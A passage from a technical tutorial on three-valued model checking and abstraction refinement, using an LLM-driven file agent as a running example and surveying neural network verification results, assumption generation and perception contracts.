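| Doshi and colleagues | a label on data, such as "personal information" | the source of the data is unsure | a person has to confirm the action |

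The parsing errors affected 6.87 per cent of GPT-5's cases. Ramani and colleagues report an accuracy of 95.89 per cent without those cases, and counting them as failures would lower it to about 89 per cent. The clinical study treats its unknowns more safely, although they come from the solver's limits and not from missing facts about the system. In the study's main comparison, the solver never returned "unknown". The label "unsure" is the closest to an unknown label in a partial Kripke structure, because it records a gap in what somebody knows about the data. But Doshi and colleagues use it to decide when to ask for confirmation, and their Alloy analysis has only two outcomes, finding a violation or not finding one.

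Adding must-transitions to a tool like Agentproof might not take much work. Its graphs already distinguish direct transitions, which are always taken, from conditional ones, which depend on a router. A modeller could treat a direct transition as a must-transition, provided that the step before it can't crash or hang, and a conditional one as a may-transition only. Two searches of the graph would then be enough to return true, false or unknown. "The brainstorming workflow can finish" would be false, because no transition of either kind leads to the exit. "The email workflow never gets stuck" would be unknown, because the workflow reaches the fault only if a router classifies some email as normal priority. This undoubtedly happens, but the graph doesn't include that fact. Xavier and colleagues' tool reports both workflows simply as defective.

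## How does refining the model remove unknown answers?

Refinement means adding missing facts to the model, which can remove an unknown answer like the one for the email workflow. It may settle an unknown label or transition, or split an abstract state so that the model distinguishes situations it previously treated as the same. Knowing what to add is hard because a real orchestrator contains thousands of details, most of them irrelevant to any one question, and each addition makes the model larger. An automatic method has to work out from the unknown answer itself which detail is missing.

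### False alarms and unknown answers

The best-known automatic method is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. It checks a property of all runs on an abstraction that has only may-transitions.

1. If the property holds in the abstraction, it also holds in the real system, and the work is done.
2. If it fails, the tool replays the counterexample on the real system. If the real system can follow it to the end, the fault is real.
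3. If the real system gets stuck on the way, the counterexample was a false alarm. The tool splits the abstract state where this happened and starts again.

This approach suits properties that a single run can refute. It can't handle a property such as "the upload can still finish from any state it reaches", because refuting it requires a state from which no run finishes, and one run can't show that.

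Three-valued refinement removes unknown answers. It has no false alarms to remove, because a "false" answer already holds for the real system. An unknown answer gives no reason to expect either true or false, so Shoham and Grumberg, in *A Game-Based Framework for CTL Counter-Examples and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement*, look for the point where the abstraction lost the information rather than for a counterexample.

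### A game that can end in a tie

Model checking can be treated as a game between a prover, who tries to show that a formula is true, and a refuter, who tries to show that it is false. Each position consists of a state and a part of the formula, and that part determines who moves.

| Formula at this position | Who moves | The move |
|---|---|---|
| φ or ψ | prover | choose one of the two parts |
| φ and ψ | refuter | choose one of the two parts |
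| for some next state, φ | prover | choose a transition |
| for all next states, φ | refuter | choose a transition |

The game ends if it reaches an atomic proposition, and the label there decides who wins. If the game goes on forever, the refuter wins if the players kept putting off something that had to happen eventually, and the prover wins if something that always had to hold never failed.

In an ordinary model, one of the two players can always force a win. In a partial model, a player can win only by choosing must-transitions. Choosing any other may-transition can at most stop the opponent from winning. A game that ends at an unknown label is a tie. The formula's value is unknown when neither player can force a win.

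For "a deletion can happen", the prover chooses every transition. From *waiting*, the prover wins by stepping to *deleted*, since the person can approve. From *choosing*, the only way forward is the step to *waiting*, and neither player can win because that step may or may not exist. The game is therefore a tie at *choosing*, and also at *logged* and *received*.

Shoham and Grumberg's algorithm marks every position true, false or unknown without playing the games out. It works backwards from the positions where the game ends, and takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. It gives the same answers as a pessimistic and an optimistic check, but also records where each unknown began. Two separate checks lose part of this information because each explores its own version of the problem.

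### Finding the cause and splitting the state

Some positions are unknown only because they lead to other unknown positions. A failure node is a position that the algorithm marked unknown before marking any of the positions that follow it unknown, so the uncertainty started there. To find one, the tool begins at the initial position and moves from each unknown position to the one that made it unknown. For the deletion question, this search goes from *received* to *logged* to *choosing*, which is the failure node.

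The cause at a failure node is either an unknown label or an uncertain transition, and it determines how to split the abstract state.

| Cause | Real states to separate |
|---|---|
| An unknown label | those where the proposition is true from those where it is false |
| An uncertain step to a state that would decide the formula | those that can take such a step from those that cannot |
| An uncertain step to a state that is itself still undecided, as in a loop | those that can take this step from those that cannot |

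Sometimes one of the two groups is empty, so there is nothing to split. If no real state can take the step, the tool deletes the transition. If every real state can take a step that would decide the formula, the result at that position becomes definite.

After a split, the tool rechecks only the positions that were unknown. A formula that was true in an abstract state is true in every part of that state, so the tool can treat those positions as already decided. The model then grows only where the earlier answer was unknown.

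Grumberg, Lange and colleagues (2006) showed in *When Not Losing Is Better than Winning* how to find the cause of an unknown answer without a special three-valued algorithm. They solve two ordinary games on the same board, one where a tie counts as a loss for the prover and one where it counts as a win. If the formula's value is unknown, each player has a strategy that never loses. The tool plays these two strategies against each other and looks for the cause along the resulting play. For the deletion question, the prover moves from *choosing* to *waiting*, where a win is certain. Only the uncertainty of that step kept the prover from winning, so the step is the cause. The method works with any solver for ordinary games of this kind, so it can use faster solvers as they appear. It also covers the whole µ-calculus, whereas the 2003 algorithm covers CTL.

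### A limit of three calls

Suppose the file agent's orchestrator calls the language model at most three times per request, a limit that the six-state model left out. On the fourth pass through the loop, the orchestrator sends the user a fixed reply in place of the language model's output.

The six-state model is still correct because the state *choosing* covers all four rounds, but the model doesn't count them. For "every request is eventually answered", the search for the cause of the unknown answer ends at the uncertain loop from *choosing* to itself.

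According to the table, the modeller should now separate the real situations that can lead to another round from those that can't. This depends partly on whether the language model asks for a search, which nobody can predict, and partly on whether the limit has been reached, which the code determines. The modeller can therefore split *choosing* by round number and leave the language model's options uncertain in each of the first three rounds. This is safe because an abstraction may contain more may-transitions than it needs. The four resulting states are *first call*, *second call*, *third call* and *limit*. The only transition from *limit* is a must-transition to *answered*.

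The answer is still unknown after one split, because *waiting* covers all three calls without recording the round. The model therefore contains a run that alternates between *second call* and *waiting* forever, which the real agent can't do.

### How a split can lose an answer

The split also made one answer less precise. In the six-state model, a must-transition led from *waiting* to *choosing*, because the person can always refuse. The statement "some next step does not delete a file" was therefore true in *waiting*. After the split, a refusal leads to *second call*, *third call* or *limit*, depending on the round. None of these states can be reached in one step from every real situation that *waiting* covers, so three may-transitions replace the must-transition. The statement is now unknown, although the person can still always refuse.

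Shoham and Grumberg noticed this problem in their earlier method and solved it with hyper-transitions, which guarantee a step to some state in a set without specifying which one. When a state at the end of a must-transition is split, the refined model gets a hyper-transition to the set of its parts, leaving out any part that no may-transition reaches. For the file agent, this gives a hyper-transition from *waiting* to {*second call*, *third call*, *limit*}, which excludes *first call* because no approval request comes before it. The person's ability to refuse is definite again, without a second analysis of the orchestrator.

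With this rule, refinement is provably monotonic, meaning that later refinements never change a definite answer. Building the refined models takes no more computation than before.

An earlier proposal kept the old abstract states in the model alongside the new ones. Shoham and Grumberg showed that this preserves old answers but can still fail to produce new ones. Their example is again the program whose loop treats odd and even numbers differently. Before the loop, x is positive and the program changes it once. The question is whether x can stop being positive.

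An abstraction that records only whether x is positive can't answer this, though it proves that x can still be positive after the first change. Also recording whether x is odd adds relevant information, since an odd x becomes −1 and an even x becomes odd, but it removes the must-transition for the first change, which produces an odd number from some starting values and an even number from others. Keeping the old state "x is positive" restores the must-transition to that state, but the proof can't connect it to the new states "positive and odd" and "positive and even", which the new facts describe. A hyper-transition to the set of both new states makes the connection, and the answer becomes true.

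### The refined file agent

The modeller now also splits *waiting* and *deleted* by round, which gives a model with 13 states and 22 transitions. Each copy of *waiting* leads to one particular next round, so the hyper-transition out of *waiting* becomes ordinary must-transitions again.

| From | To | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| *received* | *logged* | must |
| *logged* | *first call* | must |
| each call | the next round, *waiting* for that round, or *answered* | may only |
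| each *waiting* | *deleted* for that round, or the next round | must |
| each *deleted* | the next round | must |
| *limit* | *answered* | must |
| *answered* | *answered* | must |

To decide whether every request gets an answer, the pessimistic check works backwards from *answered*, as it did in the six-state model. It first adds *limit*, then the three states of the third round, those of the second and those of the first, and finally *logged* and *received*. The result is now true. The longest run takes twelve steps and includes three approved deletions. The model stays small, since a limit of n calls produces 3n + 4 states, or 64 for a limit of twenty.

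| Question | Six-state model | Refined model |
|---|---|---|
| Is every deletion approved? | true | true |
| Is the raw request never logged? | false | false |
| Can a deletion happen? | unknown | unknown |
| Is every request eventually answered? | unknown | true |
| Does a reply never contain personal data? | unknown | unknown |

The new answer assumes that the person responds to every approval request and that every call to the language model returns. If each *waiting* state had an uncertain loop, the answer would be unknown again. The owner would then have to find out whether the orchestrator has a time limit for approvals, which can also be found in the code.

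The refinement did little to settle the deletion question. "A deletion can happen" is now false in the new state *limit*, where the language model no longer affects what happens next. In each of the other three rounds, the statement is still unknown, as it was in *choosing*.

### Splitting inputs instead of states

Onderka and Ratschan (2024), in *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, avoid losing must-transitions by splitting the system's inputs instead of its states. They suspect that so few tools for three-valued refinement exist partly because of hyper-transitions and similar devices.

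Onderka and Ratschan's example, based on a bug they had found in a machine-code program, is a controller for an aircraft's landing gear with a three-bit state. The first bit shows whether the gear is up, and the only input is the position of the pilot's lever. If the aircraft loses power in flight with the gear up, the controller restarts in state 000 while the lever still says "up". It then ends in a state from which the gear can never come down, unless somebody switches the controller off and on again. Counterexample-guided refinement can't check the property that the gear can come down from every state the controller reaches.

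The tool machine-check simulates the system from its starting state. At first it gives every input bit the value X, meaning "0 or 1", and any result that depends on such a bit may become X too. If the check returns unknown, the tool chooses a step and simulates it twice, once with input 0 and once with input 1. In the landing-gear example, splitting the single input that follows state 000 is enough to find the bug. Splitting states instead takes several rounds, even with hyper-transitions.

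This works because the pilot can put the lever in either position at any time. The real system can therefore certainly take every step in the simulation, so the model needs no separate may-transitions, and only its labels can be unknown. Onderka and Ratschan proved that the method is monotonic under a few conditions, and that it always finishes if there are finitely many abstract states and inputs.

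Onderka and Ratschan tested the tool machine-check on artificial systems whose size they could vary. Without abstraction, the running time grew exponentially with the number of input and state bits, whether or not the property depended on them. Splitting inputs only when necessary removed the growth due to irrelevant inputs. Replacing the results of unneeded steps with X as well removed the growth due to irrelevant calculations. When everything was relevant, refinement took longer than checking the system directly. They didn't compare machine-check with other refinement tools because they expected the results to depend mainly on the choice of abstraction.

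This method assumes that every input is possible in every state. That is reasonable for a pilot's lever or an approval button, but not for a language model that may never output a deletion request. If the language model's output in the file agent were treated as an input to the orchestrator, the tool would report that a deletion can happen, but that result would depend on this assumption.

### Larger systems

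The file agent is small enough to refine by hand. In *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction*, Belardinelli, Ferrando and colleagues (2023) tried three-valued abstraction on a harder problem, checking formulas of Strategy Logic. These formulas describe what several independent players can achieve by choosing their strategies, and checking them can take an enormous amount of computation. In the paper's test case, several processes compete for a computer's processor and an arbiter decides which one gets it. The property to check is that two processes never hold the processor at once, whatever strategies the players use.

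| Processes | States in full model | States in abstraction | Time on full model | Time to build and check abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 0.48 s | 0.11 s |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 62 min | 0.15 s |
| 4 | 49 | 7 | over 3 hours | 0.34 s |
| 9 | 2,817 | 12 | over 3 hours | 19 min |

With nine processes, the tool spent almost all of the 19 minutes building the abstraction, because it has to construct the full model first. With ten processes, the full model did not fit in memory.

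Belardinelli and colleagues also checked 10,000 randomly generated formulas on the same abstraction and got a definite answer for 83 per cent. This is encouraging, although random formulas may not resemble the ones people need to check. Someone who knew the system had built the abstraction by merging all states in which a process was waiting. The method has no refinement step, so someone would have to think of a better grouping of states to resolve the other 17 per cent.

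Another way to keep models small is to check the parts of a system separately. *Compositional Verification and 3-Valued Abstractions Join Forces* (2007), also by Shoham and Grumberg, treats each of two components as a partial model of the whole system in which everything the other component controls is unknown. A definite answer from either component holds for the whole system. If both return unknown, the tool combines only the parts of the two components needed to decide the property. The six-state model resembles one half of such a pair, since it models the orchestrator and treats the language model's behavior as unknown. For an agent that relies on a separate approval service, the service's code could supply the other half, but nobody can write down the other half for a language model.

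### Does refinement always finish?

Refining the model of a finite system eventually removes every unknown answer. Shoham and Grumberg proved this, as did Grumberg and colleagues. Each refinement splits an abstract state into smaller ones. If the splitting continues long enough, every abstract state stands for a single real state. All labels are then definite and every may-transition is also a must-transition, so the check can no longer return unknown. In practice, users hope to get a definite answer long before that point.

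Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues, who use the same kind of splitting, warn that it doesn't necessarily lead to a definite answer. Their warning doesn't contradict the theorem, because they also want to handle systems with infinitely many states, where splitting can go on forever.

Refinement does not always remove an unknown answer. In *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026) study ordinary abstractions, without must-transitions, in which an answer can change as the abstraction becomes finer. In one example, a program adds or subtracts 1 from x at each step, and "x can be 0 after three steps" is true in a coarse abstraction but false in a finer one. The most extreme case is a "switch", a property that further refinement can always make true and can always make false again. They use switches to prove their results about the finite abstractions of some infinite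 systems. A three-valued check would return unknown for a switch at every stage, because a definite answer would rule out the later changes.

Another theorem shows that if one refinement of a system's abstraction makes a property permanently true, no other refinement can make it permanently false. A modeller can therefore add details in any order without reaching contradictory final answers, provided that all the refinements describe the same underlying system. Otherwise, one refinement can make a property permanently true while another makes it permanently false. If an owner knows the orchestrator's code but not the language model's behaviour, details from the code can't lead to contradictory final answers, but guesses about the language model can, because they may describe different systems.

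A language model accepts only a limited amount of text, so strictly speaking the file agent has finitely many real states and the guarantee covers it. But every round of refinement requires somebody to work out which real states can take a given step. This takes reading a few lines of code for the call limit, but the deletion question requires separating the conversations after which the language model can output a deletion request from those after which it can't. Nobody can read this from the network's weights, and there are far too many conversations to try them all.

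Adding detail about the orchestrator doesn't remove the unknown answer either. The modeller could split *choosing* by user, time of day or number of files, but each new state would still have the same uncertain step to *waiting*.

Splitting a state can make its labels definite without resolving the answer. The answer to the personal-data question is unknown because a label in *answered* is unknown, so the modeller splits that state into "reply with personal data" and "reply without". Both new states have definite labels, but nobody knows which kind of reply the language model will write, so the model needs an uncertain transition from each call to each new state. The split only replaces an unknown label with uncertain transitions, so the answer is still unknown.

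The guarantee that refinement finishes therefore assumes that somebody can read the hidden details, which is possible for code but not for an opaque network. Searching for the cause of an unknown answer is still useful, because it identifies what we would need evidence about the network to establish. For the deletion question, we would need evidence of whether any possible conversation leads the language model to request a deletion.

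### Changing the agent instead

An owner who can't find out what the language model writes can still control what reaches the user. For example, the orchestrator could send only replies from a fixed list that contains no personal data. The label "personal data in reply" would then be false, so the property "a reply never contains personal data" would be true. A filter that searches for patterns such as phone numbers would be less restrictive, but it might miss some personal data, so the label would stay unknown.

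Refining the model describes the same agent in more detail, so all earlier definite answers still hold. Adding a filter also means editing the model, but it changes the agent itself, and the earlier answers may not apply to the new agent. Suppose the filter returns each rejected reply to the language model for another attempt, and these attempts don't count towards the limit of three calls. The agent might then rewrite the same reply forever, so "every request is eventually answered" would be unknown again.

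Menghi and colleagues designed TOrPEDO for projects in which developers both refine and revise the model. A refinement settles an unknown label. A revision can also add or remove states and transitions, or change labels that were already definite. In their example, the property "if the robot is on and stationary, it is sucking up dust" was false because the robot vacuum cleaner could stand idle. No refinement could have fixed this, so the designer revised the model to make the robot move while idle.

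That label also appears in the topological proof of "the robot must be on before it moves". A topological proof lists the facts on which a result depends, so the designer has to check that property again under the method's rule. The property still holds, because the robot is on when it is idle.

The robot existed only as a design, so changing the model was the same as changing the design. The file agent, however, is already running. If its owner changes "raw request logged" to false in the model, the checker will report that the agent never logs a raw request, which will be wrong until somebody changes the code too.

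Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues built a tool that automatically refines the abstraction while the answer is unknown. If the answer becomes false, the tool looks for the smallest change to the model that makes the property true. They tried it on the door opener and on a protocol for a shared file system, and found it considerably more efficient than repairing the full models. The smallest change isn't always the one an owner wants, however. For the file agent's logging property, a very small repair would be to skip the *logged* state, but the owner may need those logs to investigate a deletion that somebody approved by mistake.

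## Which facts about the network can settle what remains?

After refinement, the answers to two of the owner's five questions about the file agent are still unknown: whether a deletion can happen, and whether every reply is free of personal data. Answering them requires evidence about the network itself, and some kinds of evidence change the partial model less than one might expect.

### What evidence changes in the model

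In the refined model, each of the three calls has a may-transition to *waiting*, because the language model might request a deletion. The table lists what somebody could learn about such a step and how the modeller should respond to each finding.

| Fact about the language model | Change in the partial model |
|---|---|
| It never requests a deletion, on any input the state can produce | delete the may-transition |
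| It never requests one on some of those inputs | none, unless the modeller splits the state |
| It can request one on every input the state can produce | make the step a must-transition |
| It requested one once | none, but nobody can now delete the may-transition |
| It did so in a complete run from the start | add a chain of must-transitions for that run |
| It never did so in a million trials | none |

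Suppose someone proves that the language model never requests a deletion when its input is shorter than 1,000 words. The three call states also cover longer inputs, so all three may-transitions have to stay. The owner could split each call state into one for short inputs and one for long inputs, and delete the transition from the short-input state. That wouldn't settle the question, because the long-input states would keep their transitions. But if the owner also changed the orchestrator so that it never sends more than 999 words, the proof would cover every input, all the transitions to *waiting* could be deleted, and "a deletion can happen" would be false.

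An observation settles less. If the logs show that the language model once requested a deletion on its first call, the may-transition from *first call* certainly belongs in the three-valued model. That isn't enough for a must-transition, which requires that the language model be able to request a deletion in every conversation the state covers, including one where the user only said thank you.

A single recorded run that ends in a deletion can still settle the whole question. The model starts at *received*, which covers every possible request, so "a deletion can happen" is true there only if every request could lead to one. The owner presumably wants to know whether at least one request could, so the modeller adds a state *idle* before *received*, where the user can send any request. The modeller then adds a chain of states that describe only the recorded run, with its request, files and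 conversation. Each state in the chain stands for one real situation, and the agent actually took each step, so every step is a must-transition and "a deletion can happen" is true at *idle*.

The run has to be one that the current agent could repeat. Repeating it may take many attempts if the language model picks its words partly at random, but that doesn't matter because the question is only whether a deletion is possible. A run proves nothing about the current agent if it used an older language model or depended on a bug that has since been fixed.

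One recorded reply containing someone's home address would likewise settle the personal-data question, with the answer false. Showing that no deletion can happen, or that no reply contains personal data, requires a proof that covers every input.

### How a verifier proves something about a network

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region. Such a proof is possible in principle because a network is a long sequence of simple calculations. Most of them multiply numbers by fixed weights and add the results, and many networks then replace every negative result with zero.

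Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and it remembers its previous output z, which starts at 0. At each step it calculates:

- p = max(0, b − a)
- q = max(0, a + b)
- new z = max(0, p − q + old z)

The condition to prove is that z is at most 2 after three steps.

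Bound propagation is the fastest method. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each value in the network, one calculation at a time. Here p lies between 0 and 1, and q between 0 and 2, so p − q is at most 1. The upper bound on z is therefore 1 after the first step, 2 after the second and 3 after the third. Since 3 is more than 2, the method can't prove the condition and returns unknown.

In fact z is always 0. The bounds are too loose because the method treats p and q as independent, but p reaches 1 only when a is 0 and b is 1, and then q is also 1. A three-valued checker makes the same kind of mistake when it treats two unknowns as independent even though they depend on the same missing fact.

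Case splitting recovers the lost connection. If b is at least a, then p − q equals −2a, and otherwise it equals −(a + b). Neither is ever positive, so z stays at 0 and the condition holds. But every "max" in a network can double the number of cases. Bound propagation helps keep the number down. For example, it shows that a + b is never negative, so the "max" in the formula for q makes no difference and needs no split.

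Constraint solving is a third approach. The verifier writes the network as a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each "max", and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks the condition. If there is none, the condition holds. This is exact but slow, since verifying even simple networks is an NP-complete problem. Leading verifiers combine these methods, using bound propagation and splitting into cases only where the bounds are too imprecise.

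A verifier returns "verified", "violated" or "unknown". These results resemble the verdicts of a three-valued model checker, but "unknown" has a different cause. The network is completely specified, so it either satisfies the condition or doesn't, and the verifier has run out of time or computed bounds too loose to decide which. A "violated" result comes with an input that breaks the condition. The modeller still has to check that the surrounding system can produce that input before treating it as part of a possible run.

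*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes what such proofs can contribute to a larger system. Its example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses 45 small networks. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The researchers grouped known inputs that were close together and had the same correct advice, then used a verifier to check the whole region around each group.

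The paper gives proofs for 177 regions of the network's inputs. In 125 of them, the network gives the correct advice everywhere. If an abstract state covers only inputs from such a region, the modeller can keep a single must-transition for that advice and delete the rest. In the other 52, the proof rules out only particular pieces of wrong advice, so the modeller can delete only the may-transitions for those. The proofs don't justify deleting any transitions for inputs outside the regions, so the paper proposes guards that detect these inputs at run time and switch to a fail-safe action.

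### How close verifiers are to language models

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a condition and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 conditions and finding violations of 1,182, which left 209 problems (about 6 per cent) unsolved. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding tool Claude Code, solved 3,108.

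The overall figure hides large differences between the sets of problems. These are the winner's results on six of them:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
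| Image classifiers trained for robustness | not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. The winner solved all 18 problems about the largest network but left unsolved more than a third of those about the tiny vision transformers, which matters here because language models are also transformers. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, though the organisers scored ten of its answers to other problems as incorrect. The organiser who proposed the robust classifiers chose many of the problems about them for their difficulty. When α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about these classifiers, it ran out of time on 2,994, or 5 per cent.

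VGGNet16 is slightly larger than GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2 to check whether the next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same under very small changes to the numbers that represent the input. Its bounds rely on a safety multiplier of 2, which gave no wrong results in 450 test cases on GPT-2 and a smaller model. That is good evidence for the multiplier but not a proof, so a modeller couldn't use it to remove a transition. A deletion request also consists of many tokens, and the owner's question covers every conversation, not just very small changes to a few.

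The sentence classifiers recognise certain kinds of message, such as a user asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's developers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained the numbers for all of them. The verifier checked every point in the box. In 61 per cent of the boxes, the classifier gets at least one point wrong. Such a point may not correspond to any real sentence, and the box may leave out rewordings that the developers did not generate.

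The developers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. If the owner of the file agent screened replies this way, the proof would cover only the boxes, so the label "personal data in reply" would stay unknown, as it does with a pattern filter.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) see scale and specification as two obstacles to applying formal verification directly to very large networks. Faster verifiers would help only with scale. To delete the may-transition from *first call*, someone would also have to define mathematically the set of all conversations that can reach that state, which is much harder than giving a range for each of five sensor readings.

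Even a "verified" result can be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and eight of the 13 tools lost points for incorrect answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers scored as incorrect, and the winner had one. Some of the incorrect answers were faulty counterexamples, which are easy to check by running the network. A faulty proof is worse for a modeller, because it would lead them to delete a transition that the real system can take. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that other software can check.

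### Turning an unknown answer into a requirement

Even if nobody can verify the network, it helps to know exactly what one would have to verify. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive this from the rest of the system. They leave out the network, allow any outputs in its place, and calculate the weakest condition on those outputs that keeps the system safe. Because the condition is the weakest one, the system is safe if and only if the network meets it.

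The example is an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of it.

The researchers first checked that the system is safe when every estimate is correct, which it is. They then calculated the condition as follows:

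1. Combine the models of the controller and the aircraft, allow every estimate at every step, and mark the states where the aircraft breaks a safety rule as errors.
2. Work backwards from the errors. If a state can lead to an error by a step that the network has no influence over, mark that state as an error too.
3. Group together the states that the same sequence of observations could lead to. If any state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as one.
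4. Delete the errors and every step into them. The remaining sequences are the ones that the condition allows.

In the simplest version, the aircraft can be left of the line, near it or right of it, and can point left, straight ahead or right, so the network has nine possible estimates. The model of the controller and aircraft has 99 states, and the condition, written in terms of the estimates alone, has seven. A finer division of the taxiway gives 303 possible estimates and a model with 92,709 states, but the condition has only 301 states. Calculating it took 82 seconds on a laptop.

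The network can satisfy the condition even when its estimate is wrong. Suppose the aircraft is well to the right of the line and pointing further right. Three of the nine estimates are then acceptable, because all three make the controller turn left. One of them places the aircraft near the centre line, which is false but harmless. The industry partner is using requirements of this kind to specify what the network has to do.

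For a partial model, this replaces an unknown answer with an equivalent question about the network alone. The condition for the file agent can be worked out by hand. Suppose the owner wants no file to be deleted. The state *deleted* is an error, and so is *waiting*, because the person can approve the deletion and the language model can't prevent that. The language model can avoid *waiting* by not requesting a deletion, so the weakest condition is that none of its three calls requests one. The condition doesn't cover a fourth call, because the orchestrator sends a fixed reply instead.

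The method gives nothing new for personal data. The orchestrator sends each reply unchanged, so the weakest condition is that no reply contains personal data, which is the original question. The taxiing controller, by contrast, tolerates some wrong estimates because different estimates can lead to the same turn. An owner who wants a weaker requirement for the network has to make the code around it do more. For example, if the orchestrator removed all phone numbers before sending a reply, the language model would only have to avoid other kinds of personal data.

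Păsăreanu and colleagues call it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet meets its condition, because the network is complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. They suggest either testing the network against the condition or checking its estimates while the aircraft moves and stopping the aircraft when they violate the condition. The aircraft's true position isn't available at run time, so the monitor has to use a stricter condition that mentions only the estimates, and it will sometimes stop an aircraft that was in no danger. For some systems, no such condition exists.

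The network's errors were measured on 11,108 images to find out how often the monitor would intervene. For both versions of the network tested, the probability of an intervention approached 1 as the journey got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate version.

### Two conditions for a contract

A perception contract divides the same problem differently. For each real situation, such as a car's true position in its lane, the contract lists the estimates that the network may give. It has to meet two conditions, which Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define for a chosen set R of safe states:

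- **Conformance:** in every state in R and in all the weather and lighting that the contract covers, the network's estimate is on the list.
- **Correctness:** in every state in R, whichever listed estimate the controller receives, the next state is also in R.

If both conditions hold and the system starts in R, it stays there, so it stays safe.

The list plays the role of the may-transitions in three-valued checking. Conformance means that the list includes everything the real network can do, which is what the completeness preorder requires of may-transitions. Correctness corresponds to checking the resulting model, which doesn't involve the network. A longer list is more likely to conform but less likely to be correct, and for some networks and controllers, no list meets both conditions.

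Earlier researchers used contracts to verify a lane-keeping system. They proved correctness by analysing the controller's program but could only test conformance to the contracts on data. Miao and colleagues have the same difficulty. They used their contract in reverse, to infer from an estimate which states the car could be in, and made the controller act as if the car were in the riskiest one. They built this reversed contract from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates.

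The researchers tested the correction in a driving simulator, on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. The car had to keep its lane and its distance from the car in front. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the real networks, 45 ended in a collision or with the car outside its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the journey by 2.8 per cent on average. In each of the other 12, they found that conformance had failed, so the safety theorem no longer applied.

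On test data, conformance held in 91.2 per cent of cases. This is useful for improving a car, but a contract that sometimes fails is false as a statement about all situations. Using it in a partial model would be like leaving out may-transitions that the system sometimes takes. For a language model, the owner would have to establish conformance for every conversation, which brings back the problem of covering all inputs.

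### Verifying the network and its surroundings together

The most direct approach is to model the network and its environment exactly and check the whole loop. Akintunde and colleagues proved that no algorithm can correctly decide in every case even whether a system with a neural agent can reach a given state. Model checking becomes decidable for a bounded version of CTL, in which each formula looks only a fixed number of steps ahead.

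Those results concern agents without memory. Hosseini and colleagues extend the approach to agents that remember earlier observations, and to all of LTL. Verification is again decidable for bounded LTL formulas but undecidable for full LTL, so for unbounded formulas they use three methods, each of which can fail and return unknown.

One method is to follow all runs for a fixed number of steps, which is enough to refute "always" or prove "eventually" if the decisive event occurs within those steps. Another is to look for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and can therefore repeat forever. If the desired event never occurs on the lasso, "eventually" is false. The third is to look for an invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and that no step can leave. If every state in the set satisfies a property, the property always holds.

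They tried these on standard control tasks, using networks with one or two recurrent layers of 8 to 32 units. In one task, the network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. For each of four limits on the pole's angle, the tool took 5 to 12 seconds to prove that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole within the limit forever. It quickly found that a network with one layer of 16 units violates all four limits. A network with one layer of 32 units was harder to check, and some checks reached the time limit of 10,000 seconds.

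Checking more steps ahead also takes longer. For a simulated lunar lander controlled by a network with two layers of 32 units, the tool checked whether the craft's angle was within a limit after a given number of steps. Checking two steps took 0.1 seconds, and checking ten took between 6.5 and 9.25 minutes. An earlier tool by Akintunde and colleagues timed out at six steps.

The file agent can make at most three calls, so every run reaches a reply within twelve steps and questions about a single request are decidable. This helps very little in practice, because a language model runs its whole network again for each token it writes, and three calls can mean hundreds or thousands of passes. Checking just ten passes through the lander's network, which had 64 recurrent units, took minutes.

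## Can probabilities say more than an unknown answer?

Nobody can try the file agent's language model on every conversation, so "a deletion can happen" is still unknown. The owner may learn more by estimating how often it happens. Suppose a million independent test prompts produce no deletion request. The verdict stays unknown, but a standard statistical calculation gives 95 per cent confidence that at most about three prompts in a million lead to a deletion request, as long as future prompts come from the same mix as the tests. An owner who expects a thousand prompts a year might accept that bound.

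### Markov chains with unknown labels

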